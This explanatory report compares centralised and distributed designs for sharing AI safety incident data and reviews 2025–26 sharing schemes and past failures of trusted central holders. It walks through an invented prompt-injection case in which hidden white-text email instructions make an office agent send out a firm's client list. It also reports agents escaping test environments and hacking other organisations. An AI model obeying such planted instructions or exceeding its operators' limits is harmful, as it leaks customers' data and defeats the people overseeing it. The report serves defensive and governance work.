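# Centralised and distributed designs for shared AI safety data: can any one participant be kept from seeing all of it?

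## What is shared, who could hold it, and what hiding it means

Safety telemetry is the record of how AI systems behave and how people misuse them. It includes incident reports, prompts, logs of what AI agents did (agents are systems that carry out tasks on their own with software tools), and threat indicators such as the address an attack came from. AI developers keep this material to find out what goes wrong after release, and developers, governments and industry bodies have begun to share some of it. Sharing is awkward because the records contain customers' data, product details that rivals would like to have, and descriptions of unfixed weaknesses. Any exchange therefore needs rules on who can read the corpus, meaning the combined safety telemetry from all participants.

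Companies have reason to share safety data because each sees only part of what happens. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, point out that the signs of an incident are scattered among cloud providers, partner companies and downstream developers, so no single actor sees them all. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, add that a failure found by one organisation often stays unknown to the others until it happens again. The more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts they consulted ranked information and incident sharing as the second most important of the field's security priorities.

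### One incident and its record

The following case is invented but modelled on EchoLeak, a weakness in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot leak confidential data without the user doing anything. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses EchoLeak as its case study.

In the invented version, developer A sells an office agent to an accounting firm. An accountant asks the agent to summarise the morning's email. One message looks like an invoice but contains instructions, in white text on a white background, to fetch the firm's client list and email it to an outside address. The agent does so. Two days later the firm notices and complains to A, which has no fix yet.

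A's record of this might contain the fields below. The names in code type come from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a set of common field names for logging what agents do.

| Field | Content in this case | What it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Time, model and version (`gen_ai.response.model`) | Tuesday, 09:12; the version the firm was running | Little alone, though the time helps to match the record to a customer |
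| Session identifier (`gen_ai.conversation.id`) | A random-looking number | The customer, to anyone with a second log to compare |
| Inputs (`gen_ai.input.messages`) | The accountant's request and the full email | Customer data, and a working attack |
| System prompt (`gen_ai.system_instructions`) | A's standing instructions to the agent | A trade secret, and a guide to A's defences |
| Reasoning trace | What the agent wrote before acting | Trade secrets, often with customer data quoted in them |
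| Tool calls and results | The client lookup, then the outgoing mail | The firm's clients and its internal systems |
| Access | The accountant's own login | Entry to the firm's systems, if the log includes the password or key |
| Suspected cause and repair | The filter misses white text; no patch | An unfixed weakness |

OpenTelemetry makes the fields for messages and system instructions opt-in and warns that messages are likely to contain personal data.

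Removing the sensitive fields would also remove much of the useful information. Another developer needs the exact wording of the hidden instructions to test its own agents, and so does anyone who wants to repeat the attack. In the case of EchoLeak, Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public advisories whether Copilot had failed to recognise the hidden commands as hostile or had recognised them and complied anyway. To find out, they write, investigators would need the email itself, the intermediate prompts, the reasoning trace and the history of changes to Copilot's defences.

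Ezell and colleagues propose a compromise in which the incident report gives the exact model version, basic facts about the tools and a redacted activity log, while the developer keeps the complete log and shows it to investigators on request. This works only if the developer still has the log when investigators ask for it. When they wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers contracts under which they stored nothing by default. Redaction can also fail to hide sensitive information. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered such information from pseudonymised data, and they accept that a company that logs less to protect privacy will find it harder to trace what led to an incident.

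### What a central store offers

Suppose there are four more developers. Last quarter A had 3 agent incidents, B had 0, C had 7, D had 1 and E had 4, for a total of 15. All five send their full records to one store, where a team of analysts can open them.

The analysts can link events. Say the same white text turns up in one of A's incidents, in D's only incident and in two of E's. D, looking at a single odd case, might put it down to bad luck. The analysts have four copies from three companies in front of them and can see that someone is running a campaign. Network defenders have long made this argument: the 2014 draft of the *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes how "seemingly unrelated observations" turn into reliable indicators once someone correlates them with other data. (Johnson, Badger and colleagues (2016) wrote the final version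 under the same title.)

They can also check what the numbers mean. B's zero could reflect safe agents, a narrow definition of "incident" or poor monitoring. Sidhu and colleagues note that only some definitions count near misses, and they cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. C's seven could be seven separate failures or one fault that occurred seven times, and the field has no agreed rule for counting repeats. The count alone doesn't show which, but an analyst who can open C's records can find out in an afternoon.

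Analysts with full records can also ask questions that nobody planned. This matters because categories go out of date quickly. Sidhu and colleagues observe that a technology-based scheme from before the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Analysts can re-sort full records into new categories, but they can't do that with a table of old totals. This advantage seems the hardest to reproduce in any design that hides the records, since in most such designs someone has to write the question beforehand.

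The central store is a very attractive target because a thief who copies it gets fifteen records, some with working attacks that not every developer has patched against. Gekker and colleagues favour a dedicated central sharing body, but say that a compromise of its systems could increase risk rather than reduce it. Contributors also face more ordinary risks, which the 2014 NIST draft lists as exposure of their detection methods, loss of trade secrets, legal action and damage to reputation. Gekker and colleagues list privacy-preserving ways of sharing incidents among projects for others to take up.

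### Five arrangements

The NIST draft sorted most sharing communities into centralised and peer-to-peer ones, with mixtures in between. Distinguishing five arrangements makes it clearer who can read what.

1. One central store. Every developer sends its records to a custodian, a party that stores other participants' readable records. The custodian can read all of them. A to E can read their own, plus whatever the custodian's rules allow.
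2. A hub that relays reports. A writes up its incident, the hub perhaps removes A's name, and B to E receive the report. The hub can read everything that passes through it, and so can every recipient, so several parties may build up the same collection. What circulates is thinner than A's full log, which stays with A. Removing names has a cost that the NIST draft points out: recipients cannot go back to the source with questions.
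3. Records that stay at home. A coordinator, the party that sends out questions and combines the answers, sends each developer a federated query. The developer runs it on its own records and returns only the result. For a simple count the coordinator reads 3, 0, 7, 1 and 4 and announces 15. It reads no record.
4. Records split among several operators. Secret sharing cuts each value into pieces that reveal nothing until enough of them come together, and the operators work on the pieces through secure multiparty computation, a family of protocols for computing a joint result without showing anyone the inputs. Each operator has a piece of everything and can read nothing. Whoever receives the result reads 15. (Some designs encrypt the records and split the key instead.)
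5. Pooling inside an enclave, a hardware-protected area of a computer that the machine's operator is meant to be unable to read. The developers check a signed statement from the hardware about which program is running, the attestation, and then send in encrypted records. The program works on all fifteen in full. People outside read only what it releases.

Real systems can combine these designs. For example, the proposal by Ezell and colleagues would fit a system in which a hub relays the redacted reports and each participant keeps its own full logs.

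### Three meanings of "seeing the full corpus"

A promise that no single party sees the full corpus could mean that no party holds every record in readable form, that no party can query every record, or that no party can work out the records from the outputs it receives. Designers who promise one of these can easily sound as if they promised all three.

If each developer keeps its own records, no one else holds them, but the coordinator may still learn what they say by asking questions. If it can ask for anything, it can request the full text of every record and obtain the whole corpus. Even if the developers answer only with counts, the coordinator can in effect read a record that never leaves its developer's building. For example, it asks developer A how many of last quarter's incidents involved a client database, and A answers 1. It then asks how many of those happened at a customer whose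 name begins with a letter from A to M. Each answer halves the possibilities, so five questions identify one letter out of 26, and sixty identify a twelve-letter name. With enough questions, the same method reveals the wording of the hidden instructions.

So A's protection depends on which questions it can refuse, and it is hard to know which to refuse when each looks harmless by itself. *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (Kotevska, Jha and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about federated learning, in which institutions train a shared model by exchanging model updates instead of data. It calls federated learning "orchestration, not a guarantee". It is just as clear that secure computation and enclaves restrict what the operators observe during the computation but not what the results disclose afterwards. If the operators of a split store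 answer every question an analyst sends, the analyst can read all the data, however carefully the operators split it.

A participant can rebuild a hidden figure from published totals without any right to query the data. Suppose the exchange publishes a total of 15 for all five developers and a total of 8 for the four that sell office agents, A, B, D and E. Subtracting the second from the first gives C's figure, 7. The usual remedy is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much an output can depend on one record or one contributor. Even without any figures, an observer may learn something from timing. Kotevska and colleagues cite measurements from a federated training run on a supercomputer in which the communication time per round rose from about 33 to 275 seconds as more participants joined. They note that nobody has turned this into an attack that identifies who took part.

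C's 7 is worth protecting even though it identifies no customer. Kotevska and colleagues, who write about laboratories and hospitals, argue that what needs protecting is often a fact about an institution, such as whether it took part or what it is working on. They suggest stating any claim of secrecy as answers to six questions: what is protected, from whom, through which channel, what disclosure is allowed, what guarantee applies, and what evidence supports it. For the quarterly count, the claim could be that the messages the coordinator receives reveal nothing about C's number beyond what the total of 15 reveals. Secure multiparty computation would provide the guarantee, and the evidence would be a proof of the protocol plus a check that the developers are running it. Answering the six questions shows that this claim covers secrecy from the coordinator but not from the other four developers.

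### Who might look, and whom everyone must trust

Cryptographers classify adversaries by their behaviour. An honest-but-curious adversary follows the protocol but studies everything it receives, as a coordinator would if it kept every answer and compared them over the years.

A malicious party departs from the protocol. B could report 0 after a quarter with five incidents. A coordinator could send a query to C alone and pass it off as a question to everyone, or announce a made-up total. Hiding the inputs makes such cheating harder to catch. Onobhayedo and Oamen (2025), in *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale*, observe that when cryptography hides individual contributions, participants have no proof that the party combining them did so correctly. That party could leave some out or forge the result. They argue that in ordinary federated learning it remains a single point of failure even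 though the raw data stay with the participants.

Parties collude by combining what they hold. If A, B, D and E collude, they can subtract their combined 8 incidents from the published total of 15 to get C's number, and no protocol that publishes the exact total can prevent this. If only A and E collude, they learn that B, C and D had 8 incidents between them. Split records stay hidden until enough parties combine what they hold, and the number needed is called the collusion threshold. It may differ from the number of misbehaving parties a system can tolerate. Onobhayedo and Oamen propose, but have not built, a committee of seven machines that keeps contributions private if up to three members collude and keeps its joint decisions reliable if up to two misbehave. An outsider who breaks into a machine gains whatever its owner could see or do, so data can be exposed even if the owner is honest.

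Every arrangement requires participants to take something on trust. In web security, a browser accepts a site's certificate because a certificate authority signed it, and accepts that authority because another one vouched for it. The chain ends at a root certificate, which nobody vouches for and which the browser's maker put on a list in advance. Engineers call this root a trust anchor. In a wider sense, a trust anchor is any party, key or device that a design assumes is honest and secure and that participants cannot fully check.

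A custodian and a relay hub are both trust anchors in this wider sense. If each developer keeps its own records, the developers rely on the coordinator to ask only the agreed questions and add up the answers honestly, on whoever wrote the query software, and on one another's answers. If the records are split, they rely on enough of the operators staying independent of one another. Seven operators may not be fully independent if they rent machines from the same cloud company or answer to the same government. If the developers use an enclave, they rely on the chip's manufacturer and its signing keys. They also rely on their own reading of the program, because attestation shows that a given program ran but not, as Kotevska and colleagues stress, that it enforced the right disclosure rules. A flaw in the chip could expose all fifteen records, even though the manufacturer never holds any of them.

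## AI incident exchanges in 2025 and 2026

By November 2026, four schemes for sharing AI safety telemetry or closely related records had appeared in the United States. Six large AI developers exchange findings under a voluntary agreement. An alliance of more than 120 organisations has drafted rules for exchanging reports of incidents involving AI agents. The White House has launched a clearinghouse for software flaws, and three federal agencies have asked developers to tell the government when an agent gets out of control. As far as their organisers have explained, the last three schemes all depend on a central body or agency whose staff can read the submissions. The developers' agreement may differ, but its organisers have not explained how it works.

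### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that launched in July 2023 with a mandate to establish "trusted, secure mechanisms" for sharing information about AI safety and risks. In March 2025 all its member firms signed a voluntary agreement to start doing so. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI took part in the pilot. The announcement, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, restricts sharing to member firms and to three kinds of information:

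- Vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) and data poisoning (planting harmful examples in the material a model learns from).
- Threats, meaning who is trying to break into or manipulate models, and by what route.
- Capabilities of concern, meaning things a model can do that might cause large-scale harm, for example help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

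The email in developer A's incident would count as a vulnerability, since hidden instructions are a form of adversarial input. The accounting firm's client list fits none of the categories. Quarterly totals don't either, so a member that read everything shared might still not learn that A had 3 incidents and C had 7. The members exchange only selected findings, which make up much less than the full corpus.

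In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported in a progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, that the sharing had worked. It said members had exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, among other things. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts, which could serve either a harmless or a harmful purpose. This is the Forum's account of its own programme, and it does not report how many items members shared, who contributed them or how many weaknesses they fixed as a result.

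The Forum has published very little about who can read the material. Its progress update credits its "legal and technical infrastructure" with keeping the exchange confidential, protecting intellectual property and ensuring compliance with antitrust law. The Forum's issue brief from May, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), also mentions a technical architecture but doesn't describe it. The Forum could be running a store that its staff can open, relaying messages without keeping copies, or using something more elaborate. The published wording is consistent with all of these. The test datasets suggest that somebody studied much sensitive material, but it could have been the Forum's staff or the members' own researchers.

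The safeguards the Forum describes are rules about use. Recipients can read the shared information but promise to use it only for nine listed purposes, including detecting threats, testing models, improving safeguards and fixing weaknesses in their own systems. Suppose A shares a jailbreak with D, and D's engineers notice that it also reveals how A's model handles long documents. The agreement wouldn't let D use this to build a better competing product, but A would have trouble proving that D had done so.

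In February the Forum announced plans to pilot sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier AI developers (those building the most capable models), and said it would open further channels to governments and others as needed. In May it was still working on the expansion. Each new recipient can use the material to defend its own systems, but its staff or computers could also leak it. The six firms that negotiated the rules may accept this risk from one another more easily than from a newcomer.

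The Frontier Model Forum keeps the agreement separate from reports to regulators. It defines incident reporting as formally notifying a government body after an event that meets set criteria, usually because the law requires it, and information sharing as continuous and voluntary. In slides presented at a NIST workshop in May, the Forum said it takes no part in mandatory reporting. It recommends the voluntary channel for near misses and other early warnings, and it expects companies to share less if joining a forum can trigger a duty to report.

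### The draft Shared AI Findings Exchange

In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). SAFE would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses, look for recurring failures, and recommend ways to prevent them. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the alliance was a week old at the time, and contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat led the drafting. The Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source software projects, published the proposal for comment.

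Under the draft, members would report any incident in which an AI system got into another organisation's systems without authorisation, breached confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected it had no permission. They would also report some near misses. Axios, in *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, quotes the rule that "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." A developer would therefore have to report an incident even if its agent had mistaken a real system for a simulation.

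Members would also have to preserve evidence, which Axios lists as prompts, agent traces, tool calls, identities, permissions and credentials. These include almost every sensitive field in A's record. But A could preserve the complete log and send SAFE only a summary, much as Ezell and colleagues propose. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia executive, seems to want something closer to full access. He compared the software around an agent to an aircraft's flight recorder, and told Axios that experts with access to these recorders would be better able to choose controls for the industry.

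Axios' account of the draft leaves unclear whether members would upload complete logs or send summaries. Only complete logs would give the exchange the full corpus, possibly including passwords still in use.

The duty to preserve would at least help with logs that developers now delete after a month. It might not help where A has agreed in a customer's contract to store nothing, because the Linux Foundation intends SAFE to respect existing contractual obligations (*Proposing the SAFE Working Group*, 2026).

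Axios and Cybersecurity Dive between them give these deadlines:

- As soon as possible, the member tells the organisations affected.
- Within 72 hours, it tells customers about any credible exposure of their data.
- Within four business days, it sends SAFE a confidential report.
- Within 30 days, it publishes a preliminary factual report where appropriate, subject to security, legal and investigative constraints.
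- Within 90 days, it provides an update on repairs.

Suppose A's reporting period starts on Thursday, when the accounting firm complains. A's confidential report is then due by the following Wednesday, and A may well have no patch by then. With deadlines this short, the exchange would probably hold reports of some weaknesses at any given time that attackers could still use.

The Linux Foundation's main promise about power within SAFE is that no single vendor or industry segment will control its findings. This promise does not restrict who can read the records. A board drawn from twenty companies could vote on every recommendation, so that no vendor could bury a finding about its own product, and an analyst at the exchange could still open A's complete log. A company that hosted the exchange's servers might be able to read everything without having a vote. The draft also invites government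 agencies to take part as "non-controlling observers". These agencies could still have access to the reports, and a company worried about regulators would want to know whether they did.

SiliconANGLE describes the alliance itself as the body that would analyse incoming reports. TinyFish, a company that discussed the draft in its newsletter, objects to this in *what the evidence list actually defines* (2026). It points out that SAFE would have no independent third party to receive reports, unlike NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation, which SAFE names as its model. TinyFish also found that the draft lists de-identification as a design principle but includes no working version of it. Even a working version would remove only names, such as A's and perhaps the accounting firm's, and leave the hidden instructions readable.

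A second TinyFish piece, *flight recorders without immunity*, lists a governance structure among the things SAFE lacks. The Linux Foundation promises independent governance with representatives from across the field. Both can be true if the alliance has adopted the principle but not yet set up the body, which would be normal for a first draft. On these accounts, a company deciding whether to join had no named custodian to assess and no technical limit on the custodian's staff to rely on.

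SAFE would also start with large gaps in its data. It followed incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic models got out of their test environments and hacked other organisations, including Hugging Face. Cybersecurity Dive notes that neither company belongs to the Open Secure AI Alliance. A member that was attacked could presumably report its side of the incident, but it wouldn't have the agent's reasoning trace. In September, the alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed SAFE as an open request for comments.

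### Gold Eagle

The White House clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, collects reports of software flaws and coordinates checking and fixing them, with AI models helping to sort the reports. President Trump ordered its creation in a June 2026 executive order on AI and security, and it launched on 14 July. Unfixed flaws are among the most sensitive items in any AI incident record, and Gold Eagle is an example of how the federal government handles such items when companies volunteer them.

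Mondaq's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* describes the route a report takes. Anyone can enter a flaw in VINCE, a web platform that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs in partnership with the government. They can stay anonymous or leave contact details to join the discussion with the software's vendor and other researchers. The report then goes to Gold Eagle. A White House official told CNN's Hadas Gold (*White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*) that a joint team of government and industry engineers ranks the flaws and works on the fixes. The flaw and the suggested repair eventually appear publicly on VINCE.

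So the people who handle reports can read them, and anonymity hides only who sent them. This is easier to accept for software flaws than for AI incident logs. A flaw has to stay secret only until there is a patch, after which publication helps defenders, whereas the client list in A's log will never be safe to publish.

It is less clear who would read the reports. The Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) and the Pentagon run Gold Eagle jointly with industry. At the launch, the administration had not specified which agency would manage daily operations or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). It also declined to name the companies involved, though SC Media expected Anthropic to be one of them. Because the team included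 industry engineers whose employers were not listed, a company reporting a flaw could not tell whether a competitor's staff would read its report.

Gold Eagle also distributes what it learns. The White House promises "prioritized and actionable threat and remediation information" for defenders in government and the private sector, in a statement quoted in the ABA Banking Journal's *White House announces cybersecurity clearinghouse for software patches* (2026). Participation is voluntary, and Gold Eagle cannot require a company to repair anything.

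### The federal practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which lists ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The title uses "super intelligence" because, according to ExecutiveGov, an executive order now requires federal agencies to write that term, or "SI", instead of "AI".

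The agencies define an SI control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to act. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that an action therefore counts as instructed if an attacker causes it by prompt injection, the planting of hostile instructions in text that an agent reads. A's white-text email is a prompt injection, so it would fall outside the federal definition, but A would have to report it under the SAFE draft because confidential information got out.

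An incident can also meet the federal definition but not SAFE's. Suppose that in one of C's seven incidents, an agent opened a forbidden network connection during a test, with no attacker and no harm to anyone outside C. The federal definition covers this if the action was significant, but SAFE would cover it only if it met the draft's test for a near miss. The five developers' 15 incidents could therefore produce different totals in the two schemes, and adding those totals would count some incidents twice and leave others out.

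The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the practices ask developers to share information on control incidents and near misses with two government offices, one at NIST and one at the NSA. This voluntary sharing would be in addition to any reports the law requires. The practices also ask developers to tell the public what happened as early as is feasible, where appropriate. Each office would become a custodian of any readable reports it kept. The article does not cover how the offices would store the information or who within them could open it.

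The agencies ask developers to preserve much more evidence than they ask them to send. After an incident, a developer should preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its training and testing environments, to the extent that investigators need them. The weights are among a developer's most valuable assets, and the developer can preserve them for an investigation without giving anyone else a copy.

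The agencies also advise developers to have independent outside auditors assess their controls, monitoring and incident detection. An auditor can examine one company's systems without anybody pooling records. But an auditor could notice that the same white text had reached A, D and E only if it worked for all three and was free to compare what it saw.

NIST has left the design of any wider exchange for later. In November it published a report on its May workshop, and its bulletin announcing the report, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists incident information sharing as an area for future work. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* says NIST plans to examine how its existing guidance could deal with technical evidence and the context of an incident. Responsibilities within the government also look unsettled. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its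 AI task force*, reported the same month that CISA, which helps run Gold Eagle and wrote part of the October practices, was missing from public discussions of the White House's new AI task force.

### Why companies hold records back

The Forum argues in its issue brief that information sharing quickly loses value if participants fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. Hiding records from the exchange would ease some of these fears much more than others.

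A technical design can help most with protecting trade secrets. Company A wants to know whether anyone else has received emails with the same white text, but it doesn't want its rivals or the exchange to see its system prompt. With a protocol that compares the text of the emails in encrypted form, Company A could learn that three incidents at other companies match its own without anyone needing to read its system prompt.

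SAFE, however, is meant to do more than matching. The Linux Foundation describes structured reviews that would cover models, safeguards, tools, monitoring, human operations and the supply chain. If the design hid A's system prompt and log, reviewers could carry out such a review only by going to A and reading them there.

Unfixed weaknesses are harder to protect because the details that must stay secret are the same ones other developers need. However the exchange stores its records, B needs the exact white text to test its own agents, and could then leak it. A design can delay giving B the text, or limit the warning to developers whose agents read email. Gold Eagle gets the flaw fixed and then publishes it. That works less well for agents, according to Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs. He told Infosecurity Magazine, in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat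 Intel Sharing*, that agent failures are often behavioural, with no patch or other fix to deploy. If he is right, some of these records will remain dangerous to leak for a long time.

Antitrust law restricts both what competitors may tell one another and what they may agree to do. Incident records can reveal who a developer's customers are and what it plans to release. An exchange that published only the total of 15 would keep those details from rivals, but encryption does not prevent unlawful agreements. If the five developers saw the total and agreed not to release any new agents before the spring, they could be in legal trouble even if the protocol had kept C's 7 hidden. The Forum relies on lawyers to manage this risk, and spent about a year with its members' experts and counsel defining what they could share and putting legal protections in place.

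Liability depends even less on the exchange's technology. If the accounting firm sued A, A's log would be evidence, and a court could order A to produce the original from its own servers even if A's contribution was hidden from the exchange. A technical design can at most avoid creating a second readable copy, which a court might also demand. SAFE could increase A's legal exposure, since members would have to preserve the evidence and the draft contains no safe harbour (legal protection for companies that disclose). Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, one of the companies that led the drafting, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". However, a company that feared lawsuits could stay away without objecting in public.

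Reports to the government may not be safer. When Gold Eagle launched, Congress had authorised the main legal protections for companies that share cyber threat information only through 30 September 2026, according to the National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*. Companies may also worry that a report meant as a friendly warning will start an investigation. An exchange could hide the sender's name from the agencies, but under SAFE the sender would often have to publish its own account within 30 days.

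Krell expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, because an agent that tests a boundary and fails rarely makes the news. Often only its developer knows that anything happened, so reporting it creates a new legal and commercial risk for the developer. A protocol that added A's near misses to a total without revealing A's number would remove much of that risk, but the exchange could not open the record to check whether A had counted the same things as everyone else.

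## How trusted central holders have failed

Gold Eagle, SAFE and the two federal offices all ask companies to trust a central holder, and central holders have failed in several ways. In 2011 an intruder used a Dutch certificate authority to forge security certificates for websites. In 2024 an intruder broke into a government system that held chemical plants' security plans. Two failures in 2025 involved no break-in. A court ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that its users had deleted, and the programme that assigns standard numbers to software flaws came within a day of losing its funding.

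### The break-in at CISA

CISA, which helps run Gold Eagle, used to collect security information from chemical plants through its online Chemical Security Assessment Tool. Whether or not they trusted CISA, plants with enough of certain dangerous chemicals had to report which ones they had, how much, and how they stored them. High-risk plants also had to submit an assessment of their weak points and a plan describing their alarms, barriers and cyber defences.

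CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* reports that an intruder attacked the system from 23 to 26 January 2024 through a remote-access device made by Ivanti. The intruder installed a webshell, a hidden program for running commands remotely, and used it several times over two days. CISA noticed the intrusion on 26 January and immediately took the system offline. Its investigators found no sign that the intruder had got beyond the device or copied any files. CISA had also encrypted the files and kept the keys out of the intruder's reach.

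CISA did not notice the break-in for about three days, but the plants waited much longer to hear of it officially. In March the press reported an incident and CISA confirmed that it had taken two systems offline, according to The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities*. In a letter dated 20 June, nearly five months after it discovered the break-in, CISA warned the plants that the intruder might have seen their surveys, assessments, security plans and user accounts (CISA, 2024).

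The system also held the names, dates of birth and sometimes passport numbers of people whom the plants had submitted for checks on terrorist ties. Some submissions went back to December 2015. CISA had no authority to collect these people's contact details, so it had to ask the plants to warn them. An exchange for AI incidents could face the same difficulty. If someone stole A's log from the exchange, it would have to reach the accounting firm's clients, who had never dealt with the exchange and might not know it existed.

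Spreading the plans across several holders would have reduced the danger. If each plant had kept its own plan and shown it to inspectors on site, an intruder in CISA's system would have found no plans there. If several operators had each held pieces of the plans, one operator's pieces would have been unreadable on their own. Neither design would have been certain to work, because organisations often buy the same equipment, and an attacker who can get through one operator's Ivanti device can try the next operator's. Because CISA kept the keys separate from the files, the plants had some of the same protection against outsiders, but they had none against CISA itself, which held both.

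### False certificates from DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a certificate authority whose signature browsers around the world accepted for any website. Anyone who could make it sign a certificate could pose as the site where people read their email, even though DigiNotar didn't hold the email itself.

The security company Fox-IT investigated what went wrong in 2011. The dates below come from its final report, *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012).

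- 17 June: an intruder gets into DigiNotar's public web servers.
- 1 July: the intruder reaches the inner network, where the servers that issue certificates are.
- 10 July: the intruder issues the first false certificates.
- 19 July: DigiNotar repairs an automatic daily check that had stopped working. The check finds certificates that don't match the company's records, and staff start revoking them.
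- 28 August: a Gmail user in Iran posts a browser warning on a Google support forum. It concerns a false certificate for Google that DigiNotar has not revoked.
- 20 September: a court declares DigiNotar bankrupt.

DigiNotar kept its signing keys in a special hardware device, and staff activated them with smartcards. While a key was active, anyone who controlled the server could use it, so the intruder did not need to steal one. DigiNotar had almost no records of when its staff had activated the keys.

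DigiNotar took 32 days to notice the intruder. It then missed the fraudulent Google certificate and believed by the end of July that it had dealt with the problem. It also failed to tell customers or the authorities promptly, which ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, criticises in *Operation Black Tulip*. The Google certificate was discovered because the Chrome browser ran an extra check on certificates for Google's own sites, which didn't rely on DigiNotar.

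By then someone had spent weeks using the certificate to intercept traffic between Google and its users. Browsers that received the certificate checked its validity with DigiNotar, and these checks came from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. Hoogstraaten and colleagues treat this as a very rough guide to the number of people affected. They identified 531 false certificates but couldn't rule out more. The intruder had controlled all eight issuing servers, which also stored DigiNotar's logs. The investigators found signs of tampering there, so the absence of suspicious log entries didn't show that a server had not been misused. Browser makers had to stop trusting everything DigiNotar had signed, including genuine certificates for Dutch government services.

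Browsers already trusted many certificate authorities, which made this failure more likely. A signature from any one of them was enough, so each extra authority gave an intruder another place to try. Spreading trust would have helped only if an intruder had needed to control more than one authority, for example because browsers required signatures from two.

### Certificate Transparency

Google's engineers instead designed Certificate Transparency, in which authorities record the certificates they issue in public logs. Chrome and other browsers now reject a certificate unless it comes with signed promises from log operators to include it. If this system had existed in 2011, the intruder would have had to submit the false Google certificate to a public log for browsers to accept it. Google could then have found the certificate there, probably within a day or so, and seen that it had never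 ordered it.

This works only if the log is append-only, meaning that its operator can add entries but can't change or remove old ones without anyone noticing. The operator proves this with a Merkle tree, which is built from a hash function. A hash function, H below, turns any input into a short fingerprint. A different input gives a different fingerprint for all practical purposes, and nobody can work backwards from a fingerprint to an unknown input except by guessing. For a log with four certificates, c1 to c4, the tree looks like this:

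```
                R = H(h12, h34)
               /               \
      h12 = H(h1, h2)     h34 = H(h3, h4)
        /       \           /       \
    H(c1)=h1  H(c2)=h2  H(c3)=h3  H(c4)=h4
```

The operator signs and publishes the top value R, called the root. To prove that c3 is in the log, the operator sends h4 and h12. The person checking computes h3 from the certificate, combines it with h4 to get h34, then combines that with h12 and sees whether the result is R. Each extra level doubles the number of entries but adds only one fingerprint to the proof, so a log of a billion certificates needs a proof of about 30 fingerprints.

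When a fifth certificate arrives, the new root is H(R, h5). Anyone who has kept R can ask for h5, compute H(R, h5) and compare the result with the new published root. If the operator had replaced c2 in the meantime, the first four entries would no longer produce R, and the check would fail.

A dishonest operator can still evade these checks by keeping two trees. It shows users in Iran a log in which c3 is the false Google certificate, and shows Google a log in which c3 is a harmless certificate. This is called a split view. Both logs have four entries and a properly signed root, and both pass every check so far because each reader compares the log only with what that reader saw earlier. Google and a user in Iran can detect the split view by comparing roots, since two different signed roots for a log of the same length prove that the operator cheated.

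Ordinary users won't contact Google to compare roots, so some newer designs give the job to independent witnesses. A witness signs a root only after checking that it extends the last root it signed, and readers accept only roots with enough witness signatures. Suppose there are five witnesses and readers require four signatures. Two conflicting roots would need eight signatures, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both. If readers required only three signatures, one corrupt witness could be enough to get both roots accepted. The operator would show one tree to two honest witnesses and the other tree to the remaining two, and the corrupt witness would sign both roots. But under the stricter rule, the log can't get new roots accepted if two witnesses are offline.

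Certificate Transparency detects misconduct after it happens and doesn't keep anything secret, since anyone can read the logs. An exchange of AI incident reports could use the same kind of Merkle tree without publishing the reports. It would release only the tree's root hash each day and give contributor A a proof that its report was included. If the exchange later altered A's report or denied having received it, A could show this to anyone. The exchange's analysts could still read every report, and the proof would not show whether A's report was true.

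Publishing individual fingerprints could also reveal the data behind them. If C published the fingerprint of its incident count alone, a rival could compute H(0), H(1), H(2) and so on until one matched, and would find C's count of 7 on the eighth try. C can prevent this by appending a long random number to the count before computing the fingerprint.

### The order to keep and hand over ChatGPT logs

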